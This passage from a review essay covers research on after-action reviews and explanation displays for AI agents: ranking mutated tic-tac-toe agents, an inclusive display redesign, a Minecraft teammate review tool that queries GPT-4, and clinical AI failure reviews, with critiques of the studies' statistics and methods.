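Software could help choose which rounds to review. Lam and colleagues mention a measure from earlier research that compares the value of an agent's best action with the average value of all its actions. To take an invented example, a round in which the best purchase has an 80% chance of winning and the average purchase 40% would rank above a round with 80% and 78%. But the measure relies on the agent's own estimates. In Jane's round 12, the agent gave nearly everything 98% or 99%, so the measure would have ranked the suspicious decision among the least important in the game.

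They also suggest showing how closely each unexamined part of a tree resembles parts someone has already checked. That would give assessors a sense of how much they had covered, which neither AAR/AI nor Jane's charts provide.

### Ranking six agents

Someone choosing between several agents has even less time for each decision. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rank six agents from best to worst within two hours. The agents played an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe on a nine-by-four board, where the first to get four in a row wins.

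The researchers trained one agent and made "mutants" by copying it and adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They selected five mutants of varying quality and had every pair of agents play 1,000 games to establish their true ranking. The original agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games, and the weakest mutant won 503.

For each empty square, the agent estimated its chances of a win, a loss and a draw. Three kinds of graph displayed these scores. Participants watched a game, then answered AAR/AI questions about the whole game: what happened, what was good, bad or interesting, whether the graphs helped explain the agent's behaviour, and what the agent should change. The researchers dropped the question about what was supposed to happen, because for a whole game the answer was always that the agent should win.

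Two participants ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in exactly the right place, whereas random orderings would average one. Most errors were off by one place. Participants did best with the strongest and weakest agents and struggled with the two in the middle.

Participants could have ranked the agents largely by counting wins. The four who watched many games quickly, including the only two who ranked the agents perfectly, placed 4.25 agents correctly on average, while the five who watched fewer games more carefully averaged two. Those who watched many games often declined to say what in the graphs had helped them, or wrote "Nothing". One of them saw the best agent lose to the worst, but had watched enough other games (34 in total) not to be misled.

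The graphs may still have helped where the results were close. The third- and fourth-ranked agents were almost evenly matched, with 526 wins to 474 in their games against each other. One of the two participants who ranked all the agents correctly put the third agent ahead because its decisions "made a lot of sense" in the graphs. This is only one person's account, and the study had no comparison group without the graphs or without AAR/AI.

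The form suited some people's methods better than others. One participant ran a separate game for each agent and advanced the games two moves at a time, switching between agents 357 times. This let the participant compare the agents fairly at every stage and discard a mistaken idea about what a steep graph meant. But the questions appeared only when a game ended, which interrupted the comparison. Dodge and colleagues suggest looking for ways to trigger the questions at moments that suit the user's strategy.

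Another participant listed the winners but not the losers, and later thought they had not yet watched the weakest agent, which had played in three of the seven games they had seen. A table of results would have prevented this mistake more reliably than another question about the last game.

A person also can't tell from a ranking when to take over from an agent, which is the question AAR/AI began with. The researchers acknowledge that random noise may damage an agent differently from the systematic errors it would pick up in training.

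### Redesigning the display

The group later used the same enlarged tic-tac-toe to test whether a more inclusive display would help people understand an agent. In *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with Inclusive Design Approaches*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) gave the original prototype to 34 people and a redesigned version to 35. None of the 69 had ever taken an AI course.

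A team of AI practitioners had redesigned the prototype with GenderMag, a method for finding features that suit some ways of solving problems better than others. They went through it step by step as an imaginary user called Abi, who avoids risks, has little confidence with computers, and wants full information before acting. The method is named for gender because these traits are statistically more common among women, but it is based on how people solve problems, not on their gender. The team proposed 15 changes, and the researchers implemented 13 of them. The new version gave exact chances of winning, losing and drawing, listed the agent's five best moves, and had a legend that helped users tell older scores from newer ones.

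Both groups predicted the agent's moves, looked for flaws and suggested changes. After each of three games, they answered two AAR/AI questions about what had happened and whether the explanations helped them understand why. Because both groups answered these questions, the study did not test AAR/AI itself.

People with the redesigned version scored higher for their understanding of the agent, averaging 129 points against 109. The p-value was .049 on a one-tailed test, which counts only an improvement as evidence. A two-tailed test would give about .098. Hamid and colleagues justify the one-tailed test on the grounds that earlier studies of GenderMag had all reported benefits. That is a reason to expect an improvement, but it doesn't rule out harm from a more crowded screen. They also assigned whole sessions of two to six people to one version or the other, then analysed the participants as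 if they had assigned each one separately.

The scoring is also doubtful because people who wrote more could score more. Participants gained or lost points for particular kinds of statement. For example, they gained 11 for noticing that the agent had missed a critical move and lost 15 for saying that it was learning. Someone who made every kind of correct statement once would earn only 52 points, so the averages must include repeated statements. The same problem affects the finding that people who mentioned the explanations more often scored higher.

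The largest award, 15 points, went to participants who said the agent did not consider its opponent's moves. In the 2022 version, the agent did not search through its opponent's replies, but its network received the positions of the opponent's pieces, so a participant could earn the points with a rather misleading idea of how the agent worked.

A simpler and more persuasive result is that 38% of people with the original display called the agent random or illogical at least once, compared with 14% of those with the new one. Exact numbers and a list of the best moves make it easier to see that the agent usually picks a square with a high score. It is still unclear whether the changes helped people like Abi in particular, because the researchers had not yet analysed the survey of participants' problem-solving styles.

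### Reviewing a teammate

In these studies people watched an agent play. Edward Gu, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead designed a review for people who work with an agent. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. The person then reviews the mission with a web tool. The paper draws directly on military and medical debriefs and does not mention AAR/AI.

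The tool plays two synchronised videos side by side, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the agent's. Markers on the timeline show where the agent's behaviour changed, so the user doesn't have to search the whole recording. A chat window lets the user put questions to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. With each question, the program sends GPT-4 a description of the mission and the agents, a log of events, and the current time in the video, but not the video itself.

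For example, a player might notice that the agent kept chopping wood after the player had enough for the whole house. One of the available agents follows a decision tree whose five phases depend on how much of the house is finished. The player could ask which phase the agent was in and plan the next mission accordingly.

Someone looking for faults would report the unnecessary chopping as a possible error. A teammate may only need to know that it will happen, and leave the wood to the agent next time. Predictability can therefore matter more to a teammate than skill. The team review also covers the person's own actions, as an Army review does, and the next mission shows whether the two cooperate better.

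Gu and colleagues report no results from users, but they propose a study in which people build three houses and either use the tool after each one or work without it. To test fault-finding as well as teamwork, the researchers could disturb the agent's perception, decisions or actions at random and see whether people find the cause of its odd behaviour.

An experiment with a different tool shows why studies need a comparison group that gets no review. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people supervised two self-driving vehicles in simulated search missions. Between two missions, an experimenter reviewed four events with each person. One group saw a replay with coloured overlays showing hazards and the vehicles' actions, another saw a plain screen recording, and a third heard only a spoken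 description.

Performance improved from 8.7 to 10.4 on average, but the three groups did not differ significantly. All three had a review, so practice alone might explain the gain. Dallas and colleagues also tested how well people kept track of the situation. They write in their abstract that overlays improved this more, but the average gains were 19% with overlays and 20% with the spoken description. Overlays seemed more helpful among the 28 people who started with below-average scores, though that difference was not significant either (p = .10).

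### When a language model supplies the reasons

If an agent's own search tree contains an impossible state, the agent made the error. But a strange answer in the Minecraft tool could come from bad reasoning by the agent, a gap in the log, or GPT-4 misreading the log. The user has to rule out the last two before blaming the agent.

A user can check an answer about the decision-tree agent's behavior against its log, which records the current phase and the branch the program followed. This is harder for the other available agent, which uses a language model to turn the player's instructions into commands. Its saved conversation shows what the player asked for and which command followed, but not necessarily why the model chose that command. GPT-4 can suggest a plausible reason, much as human players guessed at an agent's plans.

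Gu and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to explain robots by giving their logs to language models. One had significant problems with accuracy, and the other produced explanations that were clear but not consistently accurate. Clear wording makes such errors harder to notice. Both attempts date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models would probably misread fewer logs, but even a better model can't recover a reason that the log never contained. The tool would be safer for finding faults if it showed the log entries that supported each answer.

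No published study appears to have used AAR/AI itself to assess an agent built on a language model. The questions about what should happen, what did happen and what to change would transfer easily to such an agent. The "why" step would be harder to transfer unless the agent kept a record that could serve the same purpose as the search tree.

### Wargames and hospitals

The most direct continuation of AAR/AI is a project on agents that play wargames. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, which ran from February 2024 to February 2026, set out to extend both the procedure and the tree displays, starting with a simulated battlefield called ARL Battlespace. According to the project description, which gives plans but no findings, the researchers would provide explanations at "critical decision points", so they also had to decide how to choose those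 points.

Hospitals could use incidents to choose which cases to review. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing clinical AI failures in a format similar to the meetings where doctors discuss deaths and complications. The proposal is separate from AAR/AI, but its form covers similar information: what the AI produced, what a safe output would have been, what the staff did and what happened to the patient. A panel from several disciplines then classifies the failure and assigns corrective action. AI tools may assist, but people make the final classification.

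The panel can complete its review without reconstructing how the AI reached its output. If logs are missing or nobody can reproduce the error, the panel records that as a limitation and, where it matters, as a weakness to correct. Reviewers don't have to search thousands of routine decisions for one worth discussing, but they depend on a report, an audit or some other check to alert them to the failure.
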